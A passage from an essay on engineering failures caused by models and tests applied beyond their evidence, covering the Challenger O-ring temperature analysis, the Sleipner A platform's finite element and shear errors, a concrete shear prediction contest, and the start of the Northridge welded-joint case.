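During the call, the managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged field joints. There were seven, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage had occurred on cold and warm days alike, with no obvious pattern. They did not compare these with the temperatures of the undamaged flights. The Commission's figures give the full picture:

| Field joints after flight | 53 to 63°F | 66 to 81°F |
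|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 4 flights | 3 flights |
| Undamaged | 0 flights | 16 flights |

The total is 23 flights because the boosters from one other flight sank before anyone could inspect them. The first row alone isn't enough to tell whether cold makes damage more likely, because that also depends on how many flights there were at each temperature. With the second row included, the table shows damage on all four cold flights and on three of the nineteen warm ones. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

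This calculation slightly overstates the trend because it picks out the four coldest flights after the fact. If damage to the nozzle joints is also counted, ten of the nineteen warmer flights had damage, and the trend is much easier to miss. There was a case for analyzing the two types of joint separately, since the nozzle joint had a different design and a better backup seal, but the pattern became clear only once someone did so.

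### Extrapolating to 31°F

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what a proper analysis could have predicted before the launch. Their paper has become a teaching example; a University of Waterloo course uses it to show what can follow from judging a trend on part of the data. They took the 23 flights with recovered boosters and counted how many of the six primary rings in the field joints had suffered erosion or blow-by. There were 9 cases among 138 rings. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity:

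ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

Here p is the chance of damage to any one ring and T is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 at any temperature. Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent. The formula gives a 5 per cent chance of damage per ring at 70°F and 26 per cent at 53°F. Once the model included temperature, adding leak-check pressure, the rival explanation for the damage, improved the fit too little to matter.

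At 31°F, the launch temperature the statisticians used for Challenger, the formula gives each ring an 82 per cent chance of damage, or about five damaged rings out of six. The standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 to 99 per cent, which is consistent with anything from one damaged ring to all six. A damaged ring does not necessarily cause a catastrophic leak. To estimate the chance of a leak, the statisticians had to multiply the chances of several further steps, such as blow-by past the first ring and then failure of the second, for which there were very few data. They estimated a chance of at least 13 per cent at 31°F, against about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

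The data span 28 degrees, and the prediction extends 22 degrees below them. The interval accounts for the small number of flights, but it is valid only if the same formula holds in the cold, which no flight had tested. Like the straight line fitted to the steel bar, the formula cannot account for a new mechanism. The Commission found that there may have been one, since rain could have collected in the joints, frozen and pushed the second ring out of place. The accident did not test the prediction either, because investigators could not establish whether the other five field joints were damaged.

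But NASA did not need a precise number to choose between launching and waiting for a warmer day. The bottom of the range at 31°F, 16 per cent per ring, is higher than the top of the equivalent range at 70°F, about 10 per cent. An extrapolation this far beyond the data can support the conclusion that the risk is probably much higher and that there is no evidence it is acceptable. It could not have proved that the joint would fail, and it would have been poor support for an assurance that the joint would hold. The statisticians had an advantage over the people on the call because they already knew which variable to examine.

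### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the launch decision on the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he found that none of the 13 charts they had sent to NASA compared temperature with damage for all the flights. He argued that with a single scatterplot of that data, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

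Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn that chart because they had calculated joint temperatures for only two earlier flights, those at 53 and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures, among much other information, in September 1985 but never received them. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, since the joint's temperature also depends on how long the shuttle has stood on the pad and in what weather. The engineers had argued that the flight was outside their experience and that they did not know what caused the blow-by, without claiming a statistical trend.

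The reply also objects that Tufte plotted the wrong effect. His index adds up erosion, heating and blow-by, while the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but a chart of general damage would still have been useful that night. The engineers faced the objection that temperature did not distinguish good flights from bad, and the sixteen undamaged warm flights were the best answer to it. The reply's charge that Tufte mixed up air and joint temperatures looks weaker, because the Commission's table lists calculated joint temperatures for every flight.

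The Commission's finding fits both sides fairly well. It concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. The two organisations failed to do this over the year after the flight at 53°F, and it is much harder to blame a few engineers who had an afternoon to prepare. Boisjoly had an obvious stake in the reply, but the claim that he lacked the data is consistent with his 1986 testimony that he had told NASA on the call he had been seeking better data on the rings since October.

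Whether the chart would have changed the decision depends partly on what NASA required Thiokol to prove. When Thiokol recommended against launching, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its recommendation. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that its motors were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

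Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineers could not have proved that a cold joint would fail, since five of Challenger's six joints did not. Even the complete scatterplot was not enough to prove it, but if NASA had to show that the launch was safe, the lack of any flight below 53°F was already a strong reason to wait. NASA's managers did not accept that they had reversed the burden of proof. Mulloy said he was asking whether the data supported a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. His question was reasonable, but the absence of a limit was not evidence that a cold launch was safe.

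### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, whereas many accounts suggested that they had knowingly broken them under pressure. Her term "normalisation of deviance" describes how a group comes to accept as normal something that departs from what its own design or standards led it to expect. When the joint behaved unexpectedly, engineers at Marshall and Thiokol analysed it and found a reason to think the risk acceptable, and a review approved the next flight. After that flight came back safely, the approved damage became the standard against which people judged the next surprise.

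The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. After the second flight, the 0.053 inches of erosion found became part of what engineers called the experience base, and they judged later damage by whether it fell "within" that base. When erosion grew, reviewers relied on the model's maximum of 0.090 inches and then on the test at 0.125 inches. After the nozzle seal failed in April 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it six times in a row. A member of the Commission suggested to him that the limits had risen along with the damage, and Mulloy agreed.

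The reviews also lost information at higher levels. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. An 18-page briefing gave Marshall's managers this finding, but someone reduced the briefing to a single chart for NASA's top-level review. The chart described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Vaughan treats this as part of a wider problem she calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing what others know.

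Unlike Feynman's criticism of the model, her account implies that a better curve fit would not have helped much if each result beyond the limit became a reason to move the limit. It also explains how the people involved could be sincere. But it describes the official decisions better than it describes everyone's beliefs, because at least two people at Thiokol had not come to regard the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a repeat of the April failure in a field joint could kill people. That October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a memo with the word "HELP!" He thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals.

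The engineers' recommended limit of 53°F came from the same process. It was the temperature of the flight with the worst blow-by in a field joint, and it counted as within safe experience only because that shuttle had returned. Robison and colleagues explain that NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying while Thiokol redesigned the joint, so the engineers could no longer argue for grounding the shuttle and had to name a minimum launch temperature. If they had treated the 53°F flight as a near failure, they could have based the limit on the lowest temperature with undamaged field joints, which was 66°F.

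## Sleipner A, 1991

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a gas platform for the Norwegian North Sea, sank in a fjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991, before it had a deck. Its designers thought the project was well within their experience, unlike the Thiokol engineers who argued against launching Challenger in cold they knew was outside theirs. The designers' company, Norwegian Contractors, had built eleven bases of the same type without losing one. The largest stood in about 200 metres of water, while Sleipner A would stand in 89.

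For the same section of wall, a finite element analysis gave about half the force that the water would cause, and a building-code formula gave nearly twice the real strength. Engineers had used both methods for years on structures that did not fail.

### A wall that could not simply be thicker

Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, describe how these bases, known as Condeeps, are built. Builders cast the bottom of a cluster of hollow concrete cells in a dry dock, flood the dock, tow the unfinished structure to deep sheltered water and continue building upwards while it floats. A few of the cells extend upwards as shafts to carry the deck. When the concrete is finished, the crew lets water into the cells until the top of the base is nearly underwater, floats the deck over it and pumps the water out, so that the base rises and lifts the deck. This operation,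 called deck-mating, takes the base about 20 metres deeper than it will ever be in service, so the water pressure on it is highest then.

On land, a designer who is unsure about a wall can make it thicker, but a Condeep whose walls are too thick won't float or will be unstable under tow. Designers therefore accept low safety factors and rely on precise calculation. They specified the curved outer walls of Sleipner's cells as 490 mm thick rather than 500. Norwegian regulations encouraged this. According to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a case study that draws on internal company reports and interviews with the engineers, the regulations allowed smaller safety coefficients under certain conditions because the industry trusted finite element analysis.

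Sleipner A's base was 110 metres high and had 24 cells, four of which became shafts. Between the cells were 32 small triangular gaps called tricells. Each had a hole in its top, so the sea filled it as soon as the tops of the cells went under. A tricell wall could then have the full pressure of the sea on one side and a nearly empty shaft on the other.

Norwegian Contractors knew that the tricells were a weak spot. In the 1970s, cracks had spread from the tricell corners of the Statfjord A platform during construction. On later platforms the company changed the shape of the corners and laid bent steel bars across them. The tricells of the Gullfaks platforms, built in the 1980s for deeper water, also had closed tops with pipes, so the crew could lower the pressure inside. Sleipner's designers decided they did not need the pipework and left a hole that ended up 50 centimetres wide. This saved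 money, though Wackers could not establish whether that was the original reason. The hole also meant that nobody could shut off the water if a wall cracked.

### Eighteen minutes

The crew had lowered the base to within about five metres of the deck-mating depth when, at 5.49 a.m., they heard a loud bang from inside it, followed by two smaller ones. Fog formed in one of the drilling shafts, and there was a roar like a waterfall. When the fog cleared, the water in the shaft seemed to be boiling. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, part of a history of another Norwegian platform, puts the leak at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute, far more than the pumps could remove. The 22 people on board got off unhurt, and the base sank about 18 minutes after the first bang. Its cells imploded on the way down, and seismological stations in southern Norway recorded the impact as a magnitude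 3 tremor. The structure had cost about $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

Only rubble remained on the seabed, so the investigators worked from drawings, calculations and what the crew had seen and heard. Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, reported its conclusions within two months. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) summarises them. The team rejected 24 other causes and settled on a failed tricell wall beside the drilling shaft, about 32 metres above the bottom of the base. It found no construction fault that could explain the loss. The leak was so large that more than one wall must have cracked.

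### How the analysis lost half the force

Water presses evenly along a wall fixed at both ends, so each end carries half the load. Shear, the force pushing the wall to slide past its supports, is greatest at the ends and falls linearly to zero in the middle.

The designers divided the base into 23,000 finite elements and ran the model in NASTRAN, a commercial program, to find the forces throughout it. According to Statoil, the calculated shear at the tricell walls was 53 per cent of the correct value, a shortfall of 47 per cent. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which repeated the calculations after the accident, gives the same shortfall. An exercise from the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS gives "some 45%", and Wackers gives 43 per cent.

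The designers used large elements because they were modelling a whole platform on the computers of 1988. At first they had six elements along each tricell wall. Then they found that the walls were too long for their thickness. Instead of thickening them, they filled the sharp corners of each tricell with a small triangle of concrete, which shortened the free length of the walls and added little weight. One of the company's senior engineers told Wackers that people considered this a smart solution. The change left four elements along each wall, and nobody thought the difference mattered. Some of the tricell elements were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle.

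NAFEMS's exercise *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) shows why a coarse mesh can work and why skewing can ruin it. The program calculates stress reliably at only a few points inside each element, so finding the shear at the end of the wall, where it is greatest, means extrapolating from those points. In a rectangular element under an even load, the calculated shear stress at the central point equals the true average through the wall's thickness at that position. Shear varies linearly along the wall and is zero halfway along it, so this one value is enough to find the shear at the end. In the exercise, this gives exactly the right answer from a very coarse mesh.

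The coincidence does not hold in a skewed element. When NAFEMS distorted its mesh to resemble the one the Sleipner designers used, the model underestimated the shear at the central point by about 48 per cent. An engineer who took that value as the largest shear in the wall would have underestimated it by about 62 per cent. The exercise uses a flat slice of a tricell and simpler elements than the eight-cornered blocks in the real model, so it shows how the error arose but cannot reproduce its exact size.

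Finite element programs also calculate the forces at the corners of the elements, and these must balance the applied load. In the exercise, they add up to the correct shear on every mesh, however coarse. Sleipner's own analysis might therefore have given the correct shear if the engineers had calculated it from those forces instead of from the stresses. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a SINTEF paper, recommends more robust ways of extracting forces from such analyses, and programs that automatically warn users about the risk of error.

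The designers did look at the skewed elements. Veritec, the engineering firm Statoil had hired as an independent checker, was worried about irregular elements in the model, and two consultants went through every case. They had the mesh corrected in several places, including the tops of the cells, but left the tricells alone. They had some grounds for this, since the team's NASTRAN handbook said that results were generally good for skew angles up to 45 degrees, and reviewers had accepted similar elements on Gullfaks C, the largest Condeep by volume of concrete.

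Neither the handbook's limit nor Gullfaks C is good evidence about the shear at the end of a tricell wall. The limit was general advice about one kind of distortion, and did not cover a wall only four elements long in which everything depended on the shear. On Gullfaks C the skewed elements were in the tops of the cells. The platform's survival didn't show that its designers had calculated the forces there accurately, because a structure with strength to spare can survive an inaccurate calculation.

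### The check by hand

Anyone who knows the length of the wall and the depth of the water can calculate the shear without a computer. The NAFEMS exercise gives a shear of 2.5 for a pressure of 1, and since each end carries half the load, the wall must span 5 metres. The wall failed under about 65 metres of seawater, so:

pressure = 1,025 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 65 m ≈ 0.65 megapascals

shear at each end = 0.65 × 5 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.6 meganewtons per metre of height

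That is the weight of roughly 165 tonnes on every metre of the wall's height. The computer analysis gave only 53 per cent of this force, about 0.9 meganewtons. The hand calculation simplifies the geometry, but an error of 10 per cent in the span would change the shear by only 10 per cent. The result follows from the balance of forces alone, so it does not depend on the stiffness of the concrete. A professor of marine engineering in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the computer's figures could not be right.

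### A strength formula that erred the same way

Sleipner's designers calculated the walls' strength using the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, whose shear rules owed much to the American code of 1971. Concrete compressed along its length resists shear better because the compression hinders cracks from opening. The rules allow for this effect, but Collins and colleagues found that the allowance was far too large. The rules predicted that the tricell wall would fail under 120 metres of water, nearly twice the 65 metres at which it broke. *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Selby, Vecchio and Collins, 1997), a longer account, describes the American provisions as "very unconservative".

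At the planned depth, the wall had to hold back 70 metres of water, so with a safety factor of 1.5 it needed to withstand 105 metres. The code's figure was 120 metres. If that figure is based on the correct forces, as its comparison with the real failure implies, the wall would still have passed with a perfect finite element analysis.

If the designers had known the wall's real strength but had used only 53 per cent of the shear, they would also have passed it, because they would have expected it to fail at about 65 ÷ 0.53, or 123 metres. This estimate is crude because it leaves out how compression changes with depth, but it suggests that either error alone could have hidden the weakness. With both errors, the wall would have seemed able to withstand more than 200 metres.

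This weakens the usual conclusion that a hand calculation would have saved the platform. The calculation gives the right force, but a designer who compared that force with the strength given by the design code would have found the wall adequate. A hand calculation might still have helped, because a result almost twice the computer's would have made people examine the corner closely.

### The missing steel

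Engineers strengthen concrete against shear with stirrups, thin steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and hold it together when a diagonal crack starts to open. Sleipner's tricell walls had 12 mm stirrups in their lower part. These stopped just below where the wall failed, because the designers had calculated that the concrete above was strong enough without them.

Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, the firm that drew the reinforcement from the calculated forces, had discussed putting a minimum amount of steel at every height, regardless of those forces. The engineers rejected the idea because extra steel would have added cost and weight, the walls had little room for more bars, and people trusted the analysis. Weight had become critical because Statoil had announced a heavier deck after the contract was signed.

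The corner reinforcement also changed. The first drawings showed the bent bars that had stopped the cracking on Statfjord A. Norwegian Contractors then asked whether it could use T-headed bars, which are straight bars with a steel plate welded to each end, because they were easier to place. Their makers had designed and tested them to resist shear in heavily loaded floors, bridges and offshore platforms. Gullfaks C contained about 80,000 of them, and the construction yard had an unused batch in stock. Olav Olsen's engineers checked them and agreed. At Sleipner, however, the bars across each corner were only about a metre long, and the crack ran around their ends.

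Olav Olsen hired Michael Collins and Frank Vecchio of the University of Toronto to investigate the failure. They used software based on years of laboratory tests of cracked reinforced concrete. Its first run predicted that the wall would fail in shear, around the ends of the T-headed bars, under 62 metres of water. Collins and Vecchio knew roughly when the real wall had failed, so the prediction was not blind. But it is better evidence than a prediction from a model calibrated to the accident, because the software's material behaviour came from other experiments.

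Thirteen more analyses followed, some with extra stirrups and some with longer bars. Either carrying the stirrups higher or lengthening the T-headed bars by about half a metre would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water, for a total of about 82 metres. The wall would then have survived deck-mating, with a safety factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.5.

Wackers reports that full-scale tests at a laboratory in Borås, Sweden, confirmed SINTEF's recalculated forces. According to Draugen Industriminne, Norwegian Contractors commissioned a full-scale trial of eight test sections, which confirmed the causes its engineers had identified.

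### Designing the second base by hand

Statoil had contracts to deliver gas from October 1993, and lost production might cost around $1 million a day. Correcting the faults in the design software would take too long, so the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods their predecessors had used for the first Condeeps twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it.

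The new base kept the same general layout, with thicker walls and better details in the tricell corners. Engineers ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading. Wackers thinks nobody would have agreed to these tests before the accident. Engineers successfully joined the deck to the base on 29 April 1993.

On the day Sleipner A sank, Norwegian Contractors told Shell that the base it was building for Shell's Draugen platform contained the same error. Shell stopped work and ordered its own analyses, some in-house and some from outside. After about three months these agreed with the contractor's trials, and work resumed. Sigbjørn Egeland, who was in charge of the base for Shell, said he had had boundless confidence in the contractor until then. Afterwards he wanted independent experts to test every important conclusion.

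### Was this a model outside its domain?

Sleipner is a less clear example of this kind of disaster than Challenger's O-rings, because the error was more one of verification than of validation. The finite element program used the right equations but solved them inaccurately. The concrete was under ordinary conditions, and a finer mesh of regular elements would have given the correct force.

Even so, the engineers were relying on evidence from other conditions. The finite element method had been used on every Condeep, but Veritec had done the main analysis on previous ones, and Sleipner A was the first for which Norwegian Contractors did it itself. Its engineers had used NASTRAN in ten large studies and had sensible reasons to prefer it to Veritec's new, less tested software. But because Veritec had used a different program on the earlier platforms, their success was weak evidence about a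 four-element wall with skewed corners. The strength formula is a clearer example, because it had a long record in ordinary structures but was wrong by a factor of nearly two for a thin wall under heavy pressure and compression.

Statoil's investigators thought that even correct forces from the main analysis would not have led to a correct design, because the joint where the walls met needed its own detailed analysis. The designers had given it the same shear reinforcement as the walls beside it. A better model of the walls would not have corrected this omission. *Causal relationships and measures associated with structural and maritime incidents*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, still gives errors in structural analysis as the primary cause. That is a reasonable summary, but it makes the accident sound simpler than Statoil found it to be.

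### "No error"

Wackers accepts the technical explanation of the sinking but, unlike nearly everyone else, argues that the designers made no error. By this he means that they broke no rule and did their work as well as they knew how, by the standards of the time. No rule prohibited skewed elements, and the skew in theirs was well below the handbook's limit. The filled corners, open holes and T-headed bars each looked harmless or better than what they replaced, and each passed the reviews. Investigators could pick these decisions out of hundreds and call them mistakes because they knew which wall had failed.

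He also points out that the people looking for causes had reasons to find narrow ones. Statoil and Norwegian Contractors wanted to build the same platform again, so they needed a fault they could correct quickly. Lawyers decided early to pursue Norwegian Contractors and exempt its subcontractors, which focused attention on a few months of the design team's work. The dispute ended in a settlement in 1997, and the engineers never had a public hearing.

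Wackers blames gradual drift. After oil prices fell in 1985 and 1986, the whole industry wanted cheaper platforms, so a lighter wall or a simpler pipe layout won approval more easily than a proposal that added cost. The engineers took professional pride in using no more concrete than the calculations required, and a senior engineer told Wackers that managers had not pressed the team to cut corners. Wackers rejects two popular explanations, that the company had grown arrogant and that it put its second-best people on a modest job while its best worked on Troll, a much taller platform.

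This explains how competent people designed a bad wall better than carelessness does. The title "no error" claims too much, though. An engineer can follow every rule and still be wrong, and a shear force half of what simple statics requires is wrong by any standard, including those of 1988. Some of the evidence also comes from interested parties, since the details about the skew angles and the handbook are from a 1995 report that the design team wrote to answer the accusations against it.

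The fault in the Draugen base partly supports Wackers, because it shows that the mistake was not one bad decision on one project. But if the same wrong calculation was going into platform after platform, the company's normal practice contained a serious error that somebody should have been in a position to find.

### Why the quality checks missed it

The design went through outside review and formal quality assurance certified to the ISO 9000 standard. Statoil's investigators said that internal controls at Norwegian Contractors and a subcontractor should have caught the errors.

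One reason they did not is that Statoil had changed who did the checking. On earlier platforms, its staff had spent many hours reviewing the design. To save money on Sleipner, it left more of the review to the contractor, which had to write a quality manual based on national standards. According to a later SINTEF review that Wackers quotes, the standard was not particularly well suited to such engineering work. Veritec still checked the design independently, but Statoil chose which documents Veritec would see and issued a separate order for each. An auditor could confirm that people had followed the procedure without asking whether 0.9 meganewtons was a believable force.

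The software checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and listed the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. The ends of the tricell walls never appeared on the list, because the analysis understated the shear there and the formula overstated their strength. The manual checks were therefore not independent of the calculation they were supposed to test. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to examine walls that weren't on the list, perhaps because he remembered Statfjord A.

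After that the numbers became harder to see, because the printed report of the main analysis showed graphs for only a selection of details and loads, and most of the results went straight to Olav Olsen's own program as data. To save work, Olav Olsen had also agreed to produce fewer drawings. A single drawing of a tricell showed every bar that might be present, and a separate list gave the number of bars at each height. Where the wall had no stirrups, the list had a zero. The steel fixers were struggling to fit all the other bars into narrow walls and had no reason to notice that stirrups were missing.

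### Sixty-six predictions for a thick slab

Shear in concrete without stirrups is still hard to predict. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues at Toronto published the results of a contest to predict the outcome of one test. They built a strip of concrete slab 4 metres deep and 19 metres long, with stirrups at one end and none at the other, and pressed down on it until it broke. According to the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance*, the team approached about 350 research groups and engineers and received close to 100 responses, though the published count is 66 entries. The organisers gave entrants the dimensions, the steel and the compressive strength of the concrete.

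The end without stirrups failed at 685 kilonewtons. Predictions ranged from 250 to 3,773 kilonewtons, a fifteenfold spread. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that half of them were 1.5 to 5.5 times the actual load. By contrast, the average prediction of the seven experts at MIT's embankment in 1974 was close to the truth, although all seven were overconfident.

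| Prediction for the end without stirrups | Load (kilonewtons) | Share of measured load |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entry | 250 | 36% |
| American code, 2019 edition | 394 | 58% |
| Canadian code, 2014 | 675 | 99% |
| Measured | 685 | 100% |
| Winning entry | 745 | 109% |
| American code, 2014 edition | 2,615 | 382% |
| Highest entry | 3,773 | 551% |

The American shear formula of 2014 was essentially the one adopted in 1963, which was based on tests of beams with an average depth of 340 mm. Collins and colleagues tested the effect of depth by casting a 300 mm strip from the same concrete as the 4-metre one. The shallower strip broke at a shear stress about 2.8 times higher. In a series of beams from the same laboratory, one 110 mm deep carried 20 per cent more than the formula predicts, while one nearly 2 metres deep carried less than half the predicted load.

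This happens because cracks near the middle of a deep slab are farther apart and wider. Shear passes across a crack because its rough faces lock together, and they lock less well when the crack is wider. The Canadian formula includes this effect, and the American one did not until 2019.

The size effect probably did not mislead Sleipner's designers, since the tricell walls were only about half a metre thick. The code's error there was to give too much credit for compression, but both errors were in the same family of shear rules. Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, explain that the American formula was set near the lower edge of the scattered test results, so it was conservative for most beams like those tested. For a slab ten times deeper than those beams, the strength it predicted was nearly four times too high.

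Xu and colleagues call such contests "in essence, a lottery". They mainly criticise a similar one held at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, with 59 participants, but extend the criticism to Toronto. Entrants did not know the concrete's tensile strength or the energy needed to crack it. In simulations of the Berkeley beam, three plausible sets of these properties, all with the same compressive strength, gave failure loads of 511, 673 and 884 kilonewtons. They estimate that an entrant had about a 0.9 per cent chance of coming as close as the Berkeley winner, who was 2.7 per cent off. With 59 independent entries at those odds, the chance of at least one doing so by luck would be about 40 per cent. The winner's accuracy is therefore little evidence for the winner's method.

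Accounts differ on which method won the Toronto contest. Xu and colleagues say the winners of both contests used simple beam theory without fracture mechanics. But Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics*, describe their own finite element prediction of 745 kilonewtons as the overall winner. When they varied the size of their elements after the contest, the predicted strength ranged from 646 to 906 kilonewtons, and elements of intermediate size gave better predictions than the finest ones.

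Luck and missing data can explain only part of the fifteenfold spread in the Toronto entries. When Cervenka and colleagues varied the concrete's properties at random across the slab, their predictions ranged from 544 to 907 kilonewtons, less than a factor of two. Most of the spread must have come from the models people chose and how they used them. Cervenka and colleagues also note that designers typically know only the compressive strength, so many designers of real foundations start with no more information about their concrete than the contestants had.

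## Northridge and Ariane 5, 1994 to 1996

The American formula for shear in concrete came from tests on shallow beams and failed on deep ones. Engineers in California made a similar mistake with steel when they tested a welded joint on small beams and then used it on much larger ones. Many of these joints cracked in the earthquake that struck the Northridge district of Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. Two years later, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight because of a guidance unit that had worked well on an older rocket, Ariane 4.

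### The welded joint and its tests

A steel moment frame resists sideways shaking through the stiffness of the joints between its beams and columns, without walls or diagonal braces. The beams are I-shaped, with top and bottom flanges joined by a thinner upright plate, the web. In the joint that became standard in California around 1970, builders welded the ends of both flanges to the column and bolted the web to a small plate on the column.

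Building codes let designers give these frames only a fraction of the strength needed to survive a strong earthquake without bending permanently, because the beam ends were supposed to bend and absorb the energy. Engineers measure how far a beam end can bend as plastic rotation, the permanent angle it can reach before the joint fails. Before 1994 they expected the joint to reach 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree.

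Egor Popov, of the University of California at Berkeley, ran many of the tests behind the joint's reputation. In 1969 he and a colleague, Pinkney, published 24 tests on beams 8 inches deep, most of which bent a long way before failing. They urged caution in applying the results to other beam sizes. In the early 1970s Popov's group tested beams 18 and 24 inches deep. These also rotated far enough, but four of the five joints with bolted webs fractured suddenly. In 1988 the Uniform Building Code, the model code for the western states, listed the joint as "prequalified", and designers could use it at sizes nobody had tested.

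By then the test results were getting worse. In 1985 Popov's group reported tests of half-size joints for a 47-storey building in San Francisco, with beams 18 inches deep instead of the planned 36. One joint had an obvious defect. Of the other seven, three rotated more than 0.05 radians, but four averaged 0.017, below the 0.02 that the group called essential. The group concluded that it had verified the design. In December 1993, a month before the Northridge earthquake, Michael Engelhardt and Husain published tests in which only one of eight joints reached 0.015 radians, and they called for a careful review of this type of joint.

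Welds had fractured in almost every test programme for 25 years. Researchers had usually blamed poor welding, which they thought good inspection would prevent in a real building. That was a reasonable explanation of one bad test, but less so of repeated fractures. Inspections after the earthquake also found poor welds in many buildings. Popov said in 1997, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

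### Larger beams, stronger steel

*State of the Art Report on Connection Performance* (Roeder, 2000), a review for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes how welded frames changed. In the first ones, nearly every joint was rigid, so each carried a small share of the load, and a building of 20 or 30 storeys needed beams only 21 to 27 inches deep. To save money, designers later put rigid joints only around the perimeter, and then in only a few bays. With so few joints sharing the load, even a two-storey building could need beams 36 or 40 inches deep. Before the earthquake, no major test programme had used beams deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot, but many of the fractures were in beams 30 and 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot.

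The materials changed too. Welders had made most of the 1969 specimens with hand-held electrodes. During the 1970s builders switched to a faster process that feeds wire into the weld, and the wire they usually chose had no guaranteed toughness (resistance to crack growth). Popov's group had already used this wire in its tests of the early 1970s, but the steel departed more clearly from what had been tested. Its average yield stress rose from about 40,000 pounds per square inch (psi) in the early tests to more than 50,000 by 1994. The joint works only if the beam yields before the weld breaks, and a stronger beam puts more force on the weld before yielding.

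### The cracks

Steel frames at first seemed to have come through the earthquake well. None of the welded frames collapsed, and damage to them caused no deaths or serious injuries. Then welding contractors on unfinished buildings noticed broken joints, and stuck lifts led engineers to others. Wall finishes and fireproofing hid most of the damage. Cracks typically started at the weld between the beam's bottom flange and the column, and some ran on into the column. Many joints cracked before the beam had bent much, and some cracked while the frame was still elastic.

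Early counts of the damage were too high. Writers repeated a figure of more than 100 damaged buildings when the main survey had identified fewer than 100 inspected ones, and some later claimed 200. The final figure was probably about 100 after all. Inspectors had also counted small weld flaws that dated from construction, which made up about two thirds of the reported damage. In data on 155 buildings that researchers compiled in 1999, about 40 per cent of the buildings had no damaged joints once these flaws are excluded. About 5 per cent of the inspected joints were damaged in the median building, and about half in the worst.

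Roeder reports that an early survey found cracked beams or columns in about 18.5 per cent of frames with beams at least 30 inches deep, and in none with beams shallower than 21 inches, which fits the idea that beam size mattered. The same survey found more cracking in newer buildings, but in the larger set of data neither a building's age nor its height predicted damage.

The frames' good record in earlier earthquakes had been weak evidence, because few modern welded frames had experienced strong shaking and hardly anyone had opened up the joints afterwards. In 1996 engineers inspected a six-storey building on San Francisco Bay that had seemed almost unharmed by the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989. They found damage in 12 of the first 16 joints they examined, and eventually in 107 joints altogether.

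### The SAC tests

FEMA, which later wrote that the building code for these frames "had just been invalidated", funded the SAC Steel Project to find out what had gone wrong. SAC was a joint venture of California's structural engineers, its universities and a research body called the Applied Technology Council. Its researchers ran more than 120 full-size tests on old and new designs. Their results for the old type of joint look very different from most of the earlier ones:

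| Tests | Beam depth (inches) | Plastic rotation reached (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 8 | 0.046 to 0.069 |
| Early 1970s | 18 and 24 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| 1985 | 18 | Above 0.05 in three joints, 0.017 on average in four |
| 1993 | 21 and 24 | Above 0.015 in one joint of eight |
| SAC, usual weld wire | 24 | 0 in both joints |
| SAC, tougher weld metal | 24, 30 and 36 | 0.006 to 0.018 in ten joints |

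After the earthquake engineers wanted new joints to reach 0.03 radians. None of the SAC joints in the table reached even 0.02, and only four passed 0.015. (Roeder gives the depth of the 1993 beams as 30 inches, but the list of specimens has 21 and 24.)

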